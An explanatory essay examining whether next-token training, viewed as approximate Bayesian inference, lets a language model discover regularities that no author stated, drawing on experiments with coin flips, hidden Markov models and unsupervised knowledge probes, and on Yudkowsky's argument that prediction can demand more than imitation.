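# Whether approximately Bayesian training lets a large language model discover facts absent from human writing

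## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. During that training, the model has no other access to the world. Researchers disagree on whether it can still learn facts that none of those people stated.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a small, artificial illustration of such a fact. It trained language models on documents that contained scattered hints about a city but never named it. The model was then asked which city it was, without the documents in its prompt and without a chance to reason in writing first. It named Paris and used that answer correctly in further questions. Distances show how hints like these can add up. A document that gives the distance from the unnamed city to Madrid only places the city somewhere on a circle around Madrid. A second distance, to Berlin, leaves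 the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance picks one of them.

People already knew where Paris is, and so did the models, from earlier training. The documents lacked only the link between the hints and the name. The larger question is whether a model could discover something that nobody has identified. A model trains on a large part of everything people have written, and those texts may contain evidence of an *unstated regularity*, a true regularity (in medicine or human behavior, for example) that no author has ever put into words. The case for thinking that a model could find one rests on the idea that its training resembles Bayesian inference, which weighs possible explanations by how well each accounts for the evidence.

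### Learning by prediction

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *next-token prediction*, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the text before it. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when that probability is close to one. With logarithms to base 2, it is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for one in a thousand, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

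The penalty depends only on what the author wrote next, not on whether it is true. If an author wrote that the sun goes round the earth, the model gets a smaller penalty for having expected those words. Training can push the model towards truth only indirectly, when the facts help to predict what people write.

In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, the training data held only the outcomes of individual coin flips, yet the models could afterwards report whether the coin was biased. The bias is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that shapes the observed data. If the coin lands heads seven times in ten, a model that forecasts even chances has a penalty of one bit per flip, while a model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of about 0.88 bits. Forecasts that reflect the bias therefore reduce the penalty, even though the bias is not written anywhere in the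 data. Ordinary text is full of latent variables, such as the mother tongue of a writer who never mentions it, or the disease behind the complaints in a patient's letter. The same principle applies even if no doctor has yet named the disease.

A *base model* has had only this training. It continues any text it receives, whether a physics lecture or a horoscope, the way that text would probably have gone on. *Post-training* is the later tuning on instructions, preferences or rewards. It includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. The assistants that the public uses have gone through both stages. The distinction matters when identifying which stage led to a discovery, because a reward can come from a check against the world, such as whether a program runs or a proof checker accepts a proof. A discovery made with that kind of help doesn't show that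 predicting text would have been enough.

### Four grades of absence

A fact can be absent from human writing in more than one way, and some of the disagreement comes from people having different ways in mind. The surviving ledgers, letters and diaries of a single port town can illustrate this, if we sort facts about the town by how closely they relate to those papers.

1. The texts entail the fact, but nobody has put the statements together. A harbour ledger records that a captain sailed on 3 May, and a letter places him at a dinner in Lisbon on 12 May. If both records are right, the passage took nine days at most, though no one wrote that down.
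2. A pattern across many texts shows the fact, and no single text does. Diarists in certain streets complain of headaches more often than diarists elsewhere, and a builder's accounts happen to list those same streets as the ones with lead pipes. Each diarist knew only about one household.
3. The texts make the fact more probable without settling it. Perhaps the lead caused the headaches. But the same streets were also the most crowded in the town, and the diaries fit either explanation.
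4. No evidence in the texts touches the fact. The number of fish under the pier at noon on 3 May is an example, provided that nobody counted them and that nothing anyone wrote depended on the number.

The boundaries between the grades are not sharp. Exact distances, together with a map, entail the identity of the unnamed city, so that case belongs in grade 1. The coin belongs in grade 2, although no run of flips entails a particular bias; a long run only makes other values very improbable. Whether a pattern counts as showing a fact or merely favouring it therefore depends partly on how much data there is and how many rival explanations remain.

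Some facts that seem to be grade 4 are actually grade 3. For example, no text reports the boiling point of a compound that no chemist has made, but many report the boiling points of related compounds, and a learner that has picked up the trend among them has some basis for an estimate. A fact is grade 4 if the texts would probably have been the same had the fact been different, and if they support no general rule that bears on it. For such a fact, a learner of any design has only its starting assumptions to rely on.

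Most of the experimental evidence concerns grades 1 to 3. Grade 1 is the easiest to test, because the experimenter can write the separate statements and withhold the conclusion. Most scientific hypotheses begin at grade 3, where a confident answer from a model is hardest to assess.

A fact that is absent from human writing may still be known to people. Every fisherman in a town may know that catches fall after a north wind, even if none of them has written it down. A model that inferred this from market prices would have found a pattern no one had recorded, but the fishermen would already have known it.

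### Representing, stating and establishing

People who say that a model "knows" or "has discovered" something often don't distinguish between representing a regularity, stating it, and establishing it. A model *represents* a regularity when something in its internal computation tracks that regularity and affects its predictions. It *states* the regularity when it describes it in words in answer to a question. *Establishing* the regularity means giving good grounds for thinking it true, for example through an experiment, a proof, or ruling out rival explanations. People or other programs can do this using the model's output.

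The third experiment in *Connecting the Dots* separates representing a function from stating it rather well. The training data consisted only of pairs, a number x and the value f(x) of an undisclosed function. The models could afterwards compute inverses, going from the value back to the number, which suggests that they represented the function in a usable form. They could also state the function by writing out a definition. Their answers did not establish that the definition was right. The researchers could check it because they had chosen the function themselves, just as they had chosen the city and the coin, but nobody has a known answer to check against for a real regularity that is still unstated.

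Each achievement can occur without the next. A base model might represent the fact that bloodletting does not cure fevers and still complete an eighteenth-century physician's letter with praise for bloodletting, because that is what the physician would have written. So a model's failure to state a fact under one prompt is weak evidence that it does not represent that fact, since a different prompt may elicit it. A model can also produce a true sentence by luck, among a hundred false ones that look equally plausible, and a reader gains very little from it until they can tell which one is true.

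### The exchange over "averaged"

The question in its present form came up in an argument about how to determine what a model represents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had been working with contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a model's knowledge without human labels of true and false. The method makes two copies of a statement, one ending in an affirmation and the other in a denial, and searches the model's internal activity for a feature that behaves consistently across the two. A model that gives a claim probability p should give its negation 1 − p, and the hope was that few features other than the model's own knowledge would satisfy this.

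*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and a forum post about it report that a probe (a small function that reads the model's internal activity) can satisfy the consistency condition without detecting truth. They give a proof that for every way of sorting propositions into two classes, some probe sorts them that way and satisfies the condition perfectly. The proof does not guarantee that the simple linear probes used in practice can do this for every sorting, so the paper also includes experiments. When the word "banana" was added to half of the statement pairs and "shed" to the other half, the method often produced a detector for "banana" instead of truth. When the text described somebody else's view, the method tended to detect that view.

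Farquhar and colleagues also suspected a deeper difficulty. A capable model represents what many different people would think, and it may store what those people think they know in much the same form as its own knowledge. Their evidence for this was thin. They tried to show that the method could recover the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance and got inconsistent results, but on balance they still held to the hypothesis. The practical problem remains. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the datasets researchers have used to evaluate such label-free methods differ from many real-world datasets in ways that could make the results overoptimistic.

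One commenter on the post objected that the search had been hopeless from the start, at least in a base model like Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that Farquhar and colleagues mainly used. The commenter argued that training had made such a model a simulator of the processes by which humans produce text, so it had no secret knowledge of its own to find. The nearest thing would be a "Bayesian-averaged" opinion of all humans on a topic, which the model would work out first and then adjust to fit the kind of writer it was simulating.

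Another participant replied that a base model would predict better if it could tell when a character was making false claims. The reader asked what "false" meant. The reader did not dispute the point if it meant contrary to general human opinion, but could not see how a model with only its training data and roughly Bayesian reasoning would find out that a claim was contrary to objective fact where fact and opinion differ.

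The answer was a story about a mother who bakes cookies. Her children all say that they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, unaware that their father has already eaten them. When the children go into the kitchen, a model that predicted the next sentence from their average opinion would expect cookies there and be wrong. A model can predict the text better if it has a concept of what is really the case, separate from what anyone in the story thinks. The second reason given was that keeping one account of reality and treating fictions and errors as small departures from it is more economical than learning a new reality for each story.

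The reader conceded that "averaged" was the wrong word and said the process would be "some approximation to Bayesianism". A large enough model could discover something, whether or not any human already had, if the training data held enough evidence of it and it was useful for predicting tokens. The reader added that this would probably be easier if some people had already discovered it and written about it. The reader also doubted that a model would store truths in a recognisably different way from widely shared beliefs such as vampire lore.

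The concession goes much further than the story that prompted it. The children are wrong about the cookies, but the narrator is right and says outright that the father ate them. The example therefore shows why a predictor should separate the truth from the characters' opinions, but leaves open whether it could separate the truth from every author's opinions. That is harder, and finding a regularity that no author has stated requires it. In a footnote to the post, Farquhar and colleagues had also expressed doubt about the Bayesian premise, because computing such probabilities is extremely demanding, even approximately.

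The change of word matters, though, because a model can do better than a typical person in two ways without discovering any fact that everyone had missed. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) sets out a formal model in which averaging alone gives an imitator an advantage, because individual people make different errors and the error of their average answer is smaller than their average error. An imitator can also answer questions about water like a hydrologist, because the people who write about water tend to be hydrologists. But if all the diarists in the port town blame their headaches on the sea air, averaging their opinions still gives the sea air, however many diaries the model reads. Inferring the cause from the diaries and the builder's accounts together could point to the pipes.

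Those who think discovery is possible argue that training can push a model to represent an unstated regularity that makes text easier to predict, even if no author knew of it. Some critics reply that models are trained to predict what people would write, so a model will follow human beliefs even where they are false. Others hold that a statistical learner can only recombine and extend the patterns in its data, and that forming a new theory takes something that prediction does not provide.

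## How next-token training approximates Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. A learner begins with a *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations to which it gives any probability at all. Each hypothesis h has a *prior*, its probability before the evidence, and Bayes' rule turns this into a *posterior*, its probability after the learner has seen the data D:

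P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

P(D | h) is the probability of getting exactly these data if h is true. P(D) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. A hypothesis therefore becomes more probable when the data are more probable under it than they are on average. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, so the contents of the hypothesis space matter a great deal. Some theorists imagine an ideal learner whose space includes every computable hypothesis.

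To forecast the next observation x, a Bayesian learner uses all the hypotheses at once, weighting the forecast of each by its posterior:

P(x | D) = the sum, over all h, of P(x | h, D) × P(h | D)

This forecast is the *posterior predictive*. The weights depend on the priors and on how well each hypothesis has predicted the data. Unlike in an average of opinions, they don't depend on how many people believe each hypothesis.

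### Why log loss rewards correct probabilities

Next-token training is connected to Bayesian inference through the log loss, although no step of the training applies Bayes' rule. The log loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones. For the coin that lands heads seven times in ten, a model that gives heads the probability q has an average penalty of −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even guess. At q = 0.9 it is 1.10 bits, so an overconfident forecast can do worse than an even guess. With any number of possible tokens, matching the true probabilities still gives the lowest average penalty, because the penalty equals the unavoidable randomness of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probabilities and is zero only when the two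 match.

Now suppose that each training sequence records the flips of a different coin, and each coin has its own hidden bias. For someone who has seen only the flips so far, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is the posterior predictive, where the prior is the share of each bias among the coins in the training data. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove more generally that the forecaster with the lowest possible expected log loss outputs the posterior predictive. The proof applies to any kind of network, so it identifies the target of training but leaves open whether a particular network can represent that forecast and whether training would find it.

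A Bayesian learner also pays a limited price while it is still learning. Let M(D) be the probability that it gives to the whole sequence of data. This is the sum of P(h) × P(D | h) over all the hypotheses, and since no term in the sum is negative, M(D) is at least as large as the term for any single h. The total log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply and their logarithms add. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides therefore gives

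total loss of the Bayesian learner ≤ total loss of h + log₂ (1 / P(h))

If a hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000, the learner's total loss over the entire sequence is at most about 10 bits more than it would have been using that hypothesis from the start. Over a million tokens, the extra loss averages at most about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. A limit of this kind applies to every hypothesis in the space, whether or not any author has thought of it.

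### Eighty-four observations

The port town from the previous section shows how evidence for an unstated pattern adds up. Suppose that 70% of the health entries written by people in houses with lead pipes mention a headache. Under the rival hypothesis, the figure is 50%. The learner gives the 70% pattern a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 999 to 1 against it.

An entry that mentions a headache multiplies the odds in favour of the pattern by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, which is a gain of 0.485 bits. An entry that doesn't mention one multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is a loss of 0.737 bits. If the pattern is real, the average gain per entry is

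0.7 × 0.485 − 0.3 × 0.737 ≈ 0.119 bits

This 0.119 bits is also the difference between the penalties of 1 bit and 0.88 bits above. On average, the evidence an observation gives for the pattern equals the log loss a model saves by forecasting with it. Odds of 999 to 1 against the pattern correspond to 9.96 bits, and 9.96 divided by 0.119 is about 84, so the pattern reaches even odds after about 84 entries on average.

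At that point, chance typically shifts the total by about five bits in either direction, so one set of 84 entries might leave the odds at 35 to 1 against the pattern and another at 35 to 1 in favour. By 168 entries, the average has risen to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The number of entries needed grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks, so a pattern with a prior of one in a million needs about 168 entries to reach even odds.

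None of the diarists needs to have noticed the pattern, and each may have written only one entry. But the calculation assumes that the pattern is in the learner's hypothesis space, that the learner can tell which houses have lead pipes, and that it keeps an exact count. In a language model's training data, the 84 entries would be in different documents, separated by vast amounts of other text. The model would have to accumulate the evidence in its *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

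Much of the research on whether language models are Bayesian concerns in-context learning, which differs from training in that the weights stay fixed. The model infers from the prompt what kind of source produced the text and what is likely to come next. It can use only the evidence in the prompt and what training has already put into the weights.

### Inference in the weights

A Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every possible setting of the weights, but training keeps just one setting. The usual procedure, *stochastic gradient descent*, moves the weights slightly after each small random batch of data, and the movements are noisy because the batches differ. If the steps stay the same size, this noise keeps the weights wandering around a good setting. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with the right step size and other training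 parameters, the settings the weights pass through are distributed approximately like a Bayesian posterior.

According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match is exact only if the noise is equally strong in every direction, stays the same throughout, and has one particular overall strength. Someone could try to arrange training to meet these conditions, but the result gives no reason to think that ordinary language-model training meets them.

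A more direct approach is to compare the result of training with the result of Bayesian inference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* for small networks that sort images, film reviews and other data into two classes. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same examples, each from a different random start, until each network made no errors on those examples. They then counted how often the networks gave each pattern of answers on a set of new examples. They also estimated how often the same pattern would come up if one set the weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training examples. This procedure is Bayesian inference with a prior that comes from the design of the network.

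The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several kinds of network and several variants of gradient descent. The Bayesian probabilities of different answer patterns varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the patterns with high probability, which were simple and had few errors. The remaining differences depended on details such as the batch size, but Mingard and colleagues concluded that the preference for simplicity comes mainly from the network's design, and that gradient descent largely preserves it.

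This built-in form of Occam's razor favours discovery, since one regularity behind many observations is often simpler than a separate account of each. But classifying film reviews without error is very different from predicting text, where even a perfect forecaster would often be surprised. The networks in the experiment also went through a fixed set of examples until they fitted them, whereas developers of language models often have so much text that they use each piece only once.

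*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) argues that ordinary training pursues the same objective as Bayesian inference when the network sees each example only once. A network that goes through the same data many times can lower its penalty by becoming certain of the recorded answers, which makes its probabilities too extreme for new data. Averaging over a Bayesian posterior protects against this. In a single pass, however, every batch is a fresh sample from the process that produced the text, so each step directly reduces the expected penalty on unseen text. Aitchison concludes that Bayesian inference should then offer no advantage in avoiding overfitting or in *calibration*, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur.

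This purely theoretical argument gives a reason to expect good probabilities from a language model, but the reason would hold even if the model's training were not Bayesian at all. The argument also describes where training ends up, not how quickly it gets there. With small enough steps, gradient descent reaches a setting that no small change would improve. The Bayesian learner's total loss along the way has a 10-bit limit, but the argument gives no such limit for gradient descent. Each diary entry about a headache changes the weights a little, and no theorem guarantees that 84 such changes are enough.

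### Inference in the prompt

In 2022, Xie and colleagues gave the first theoretical account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They treated training text as a mixture of *hidden Markov models*, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. Each model in the mixture represented a different underlying concept. An ideal predictor trained on such a mixture would infer from the examples in a prompt which concept had produced them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result depends on assumptions about how distinguishable and regular the concepts are, and that it does not prove that a model handles an arbitrary prompt in ordinary language this way.

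Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior. In one task, each sequence revealed part of a new code that matched 20 symbols one to one with 20 others. The correct forecast spreads its probability evenly over the symbols the code hasn't used yet, so with eight left the uncertainty is 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many to memorise. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. In another task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model, and the transformer tracked the hidden states with an average error of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long as those in training. An equally large network without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks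 up earlier tokens, was off by about 0.4 bits.

These tasks supply the hypothesis space in advance. The prompt even listed the probabilities governing each hidden Markov model, so the network only had to work out the current state. Discovering a regularity also requires choosing between kinds of explanation. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests this with functions on the numbers 0 to 15. Each function is either a shift, which adds the same amount to every number and starts again at 0 after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one matching. There are 16 shifts and about 2 × 10¹³ matchings. The first pair of input and output fixes the size of the shift. If the function is a shift, the second output is then certain, while an arbitrary matching would produce it with a probability of 1 in 15. Further pairs that fit the shift therefore favour it, the simpler explanation,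 over a matching. Starting from even odds, two pairs that fit a shift raise its probability to 94%, and three raise it to 99.5%.

A small transformer learned to make this choice with an average error of 0.12 bits. It came within about 0.01 bits when the special functions were ones that return every number to itself after two applications. It failed on the slightly harder rule of multiplying by one number and adding another, with an error of 1.11 bits, and a network about nine times as large did no better. For this rule, Dalal and colleagues did not try the special training schedule and longer training they had used for shifts, so a different method might succeed. Still, the failure gives some support to Farquhar and colleagues' doubt about whether a model could carry out the computation. A model may fail to learn a hypothesis that has plenty of evidence in its favour because training doesn't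 find a way to check it.

Large language models have had no such specialised training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for signs of Bayesian inference inside six openly available ones. They built on Shai and colleagues (2024), who had trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and found that the networks' activations encoded the *belief state*, the posterior over the hidden states given the symbols so far. Balcells and colleagues gave the larger models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

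At the best layer, the probes recovered between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief state, but almost none when the researchers shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones. The models also seemed to use this information. Their forecasts became much worse when the researchers moved the activity to a different point in the same region, but stayed about as good when they replaced it with the activity for the correct belief state. The forecasts took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to stop improving. The result shows that a model trained on ordinary text can carry out something close to Bayesian inference on an unfamiliar process, but not how often models do so, because the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well.

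In the proof by Agarwal and colleagues, the prior is the mixture of tasks in the training data, so a learner that kept strictly to that prior would give no weight to a task absent from the data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes a related 2023 finding by Raventós and colleagues that when a transformer fits linear relationships from examples in the prompt, the method it effectively uses changes with the variety of tasks in its training.

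### Where the forecasts stop being Bayesian

De Finetti proved a theorem about forecasters that ignore the order of observations when it carries no information, as with coin flips. Such a forecaster behaves exactly as if it had a prior over some latent variable, such as the coin's bias, and updated it by Bayes' rule, even if nobody built the variable in. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) turns this into a test. A model receives 50 flips and gives the probability of heads on the next one. It then generates 25 more flips from its own forecasts and gives the probability again. Averaged over many such runs, the probability should stay the same, because the generated flips provide no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

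Falck and colleagues tested language models on coin flips. Most passed when they generated 25 flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. When the models generated 100, more of them deviated from the Bayesian reference. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

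That conclusion is too broad. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 flips. The largest GPT-3 model also did better on coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because the later two had been instruction-tuned, so some of the departure may come from post-training. And the test assumes that the model should treat the order of the flips as irrelevant, but a list of zeros and ones on the web may come from a person trying to look random or from a process that changes over time. A Bayesian learner that gave weight to those possibilities would also fail the test. *Position* (2026) similarly attributes such departures to the mixed nature of the training data and the design of the prompts. The violations show that the models were not doing clean inference about a coin,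 but they may still have been doing a rougher inference over many kinds of text. The forecasts can still need correcting in practice, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a way of stabilising a model's predictions so that they behave like those of a coherent forecaster.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, later asked tuned models to state posteriors explicitly. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave each model the priors, all the distributions it needed and the results of up to six experiments. Models that had to answer immediately ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than an ideal Bayesian learner that chose its own experiments. Newer models that could reason in writing before answering came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version where the posterior has no exact formula, models without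 tools made up simulation results or approximated too crudely. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal learner.

This skill is impressive, but it consists of applying Bayes' rule mathematically to hypotheses that someone else has listed. Dalal and colleagues tested several large models on a task without listed hypotheses. The prompts showed pairs from a function that returns each number to itself after two applications, but said only that the function was one-to-one. When three models had to think step by step, they were right 6% to 9% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. GPT-4o correctly reasoned that the answer had to be one of the unused numbers, but didn't identify the pattern. Its immediate next-token predictions were right 21% of the time, which suggests that they reflected a regularity its written reasoning missed. The samples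 were small, and the prompt had a single form. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

### The sense that the evidence supports

The log-loss proof gives good reason to think that training pushes forecasts towards the posterior predictive, and the prompt experiments show that transformers can get close to it when the necessary computation is simple. Finding a regularity that no document states requires more, because the evidence for it is spread over documents that never share a prompt. Training itself would have to weigh that evidence roughly as Bayes' rule does.

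The evidence for that is much weaker. Mingard and colleagues found that training agreed with Bayesian inference, but they tested small classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a posterior over the weights, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* adds that no such claim follows from tests like theirs. Filbry and colleagues also found evidence against a consistent set of probabilities in the weights. They asked models about related future events, such as whether a film's rating would pass different thresholds. When they asked each question in a separate chat, so that only the weights connected the answers, almost every combination of model and rule gave contradictory probabilities in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked everything in one chat, the probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Pro were contradictory in 10% of the scenarios and those from a Gemma 4 model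 in one of 30. These were tuned models stating numbers, and a base model's forecasts might be more consistent.

The defensible claim is that next-token training rewards the forecasts a Bayesian learner would make, and tends to reach them through fairly simple functions. The figure of 84 observations applies to an ideal learner that already considers the right hypothesis. A language model might need many times that number, or might never form the hypothesis. But whenever its forecasts come to reflect the pattern, its loss falls by the same 0.119 bits per observation, so training favors the change even if no author ever described the pattern.

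## The case that a predictor can learn what no author knew

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it. His argument covers any model that learns by next-token prediction, including OpenAI's GPT series. An imitator only has to write something that a person might plausibly have written, but a predictor has to give a high probability to what a particular person actually wrote, which can take skill or knowledge that the writer didn't need.

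### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Anyone can write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. The product comes first, so the predictor has to find the factors. That is easy for 8,633. If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can still multiply them instantly, but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time on existing computers. A predictor that can't factor the product must spread its probability over an enormous number of candidates, which gives it a log loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime. A predictor that can factor it has a loss of at most about one bit, because either prime could come first. If the writer had put the primes before the product, the predictor would only have needed to multiply.

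He makes the same point with hash functions, which turn a text into a short scrambled code. Cryptographers design them to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Some web pages list such codes, each followed by the text it came from, so predicting those texts means reversing the function.

In both examples the author already knew the answer, so the predictor learns no fact that the author didn't know, though it needs an ability the author lacked. Yudkowsky's other examples come closer to discovery. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports what happened on a certain day. The writers only had to observe the outcome and write it down, but a model that has read only the beginning of the text has to forecast it, which perhaps nobody could have done. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*,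 a more recent essay, illustrates the argument with doctors' notes. A doctor can record that a patient's fever has gone after examining the patient, but predicting that line from the previous week's notes takes an understanding of the illness, possibly a better one than the doctor has.

Yudkowsky points out that training also rewards a model for predicting human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who can predict a person's mistakes can play that person without being equally error-prone. In his most extreme example, someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo". He imagines a mind that has read the person's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%, for a log loss of 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for a predictor that treated the word as five random letters. The speaker needed no particular skill to say the word. Yudkowsky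 doesn't claim that any GPT could predict it this well.

Even the best human forecaster's probabilities for the list of large primes would be far from the true ones. A model that matched that forecaster could still reduce its loss by learning to factor, so training would keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level. The lowest achievable loss depends on how much the earlier text determines what comes next, not on human ability.

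### The world that the texts describe

People who think of a language model as a simulator make a broader argument. In their view, the model learns a general rule for how texts continue, much as physical law is a rule for how events unfold. Its knowledge is then limited by what all its training texts together imply about which outcomes follow from which conditions, rather than by what the most capable author knew.

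Suppose hundreds of captains have recorded the wind when they left port and how many days they took to arrive. Each captain knows a few dozen voyages, but a learner with all the logbooks may be able to work out how the length of a passage depends on the wind much more exactly than any captain could say. If it had unlimited records of every possible starting condition, it could get the right probabilities by counting outcomes. With fewer records, it can look for a compact rule that fits them, and such a rule also gives predictions for winds that no captain has met.

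Those predictions may be wrong. Proponents of the simulator view acknowledge that several rules can fit all the recorded cases but give different predictions for other cases, and that a few pages of text leave much about the situation that produced them undetermined. Millidge raises a similar difficulty in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025). According to the simulator argument, the logbooks as a whole set the limit on what a model can learn, but a model with only those logbooks may be unable to choose between the rules that fit them.

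In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever argued that it could, because predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For human writing, he said, this includes the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce people's behaviour. He argued that a good enough model could then work out what a person with far greater mental ability than any real person would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

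Imagining a wiser person is a weak basis for discovery on its own. A model might learn how excellent scientists reason, but the scientist it imagines would still have only the evidence in the training texts and the prompt. Sutskever's claim is also about models that predict *well*, and how well real models will come to predict is a separate question. When he spoke to Patel again in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. This is compatible with his earlier claim, which described what very good prediction would require rather than what existing models can do.

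### Three conditions for a discovery

The forum commenter who replaced the word "averaged" with approximate Bayesian inference made a more careful claim than either of these. A model could discover something no human has if the texts contain enough evidence of it, knowing it helps to predict tokens, and the model is large enough.

In the discussion of *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky proposed training a model only on scientific papers up to 2010, each headed by its date and title, and then having it write papers from titles dated 2020. Someone objected that a 2020 paper might describe a species of bacteria that nobody knew of in 2010. No one could derive the species' properties from first principles. The older papers might support a rough guess from related bacteria, but they can't settle the details, so the first condition, that the texts contain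 enough evidence, is not met.

Another participant replied that Darwin saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist to feed from it. A written description of the flower, together with naturalists' writing on insect pollination, could have supported the same inference. This case meets the first condition, even though no text mentioned the moth. The participant who had raised the bacteria conceded that some things can be pieced together this way, but maintained that much of important science consists of surprises. Both can be right, because a model lowers its loss by predicting the inferable parts of a paper even if it can't predict the rest.

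The second condition is that knowing the fact must help the model predict text. The pattern of headaches in houses with lead pipes meets this condition, because using it lowers the average loss on the relevant diary entries. The passage to Lisbon, which a ledger and a letter together limit to nine days, fails it if no other text depends on the passage's length. Training then does not reward the model for working out the length, even though the evidence is as good as it could be.

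A regularity can also help a model predict some texts and not others. Knowing that bloodletting doesn't cure fevers doesn't help it predict a physician's letter praising the treatment, but it could help it predict entries in a burial register that records which patients the physician had treated. A truth is therefore useful for prediction when its consequences show up in the text, even if the writer believes the opposite.

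The third condition, size, is easy to meet for small primes. There are 25 primes below 100 and 325 products of two of them, so even a small network has room to store all the factors. For primes of 300 digits, such a table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The network would have to compute the factors instead, within the fixed number of computational steps it has before it must give its probabilities for the next token. Yudkowsky mentions this constraint when he notes that a model has to predict on the fly text that its author may have spent hours or days on.

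A model needs enough capacity and enough computation for each token, but its training must also produce weights that use both. The larger network that Dalal and colleagues tried failed on the same rule as the smaller one.

### A hard task does not guarantee a capable learner

A model that can't factor large numbers can keep incurring a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on every such line. Gradient descent depends on partial progress, and with a good hash function a nearly correct guess is no more useful than any other wrong guess. If the same list appears on many websites, the model may memorise it, which lowers the loss without teaching the model to reverse the function. Otherwise it can reduce its loss far more easily by learning common patterns elsewhere in the text.

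For most regularities in the world, unlike codes and primes, partial knowledge improves prediction. A model that knows a little about how fevers develop will predict medical notes slightly better, and a model that knows more will do better still. One participant in the discussion of the 2020 papers similarly observed that even GPT-3 could extrapolate science slightly, and that this ability would grow more gradually than the ability to reverse hashes. Codes and primes show well that predicting text can require abilities beyond any human's, but they are poor examples of what training is likely to teach.

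Yudkowsky ended his essay with the stronger claim that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, which he called a "naked mathematical truth". A critic replying under the essay agreed that the task can require more than human intelligence but rejected the comparison, because human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything observable in the universe. For example, the physicists who analysed the data that revealed the Higgs boson needed a model of what vast numbers of particle collisions would produce. The critic argued that the two tasks are about equally hard given unlimited resources, but that real people and models have limited resources and differ in what they try to predict and how they can compute it.

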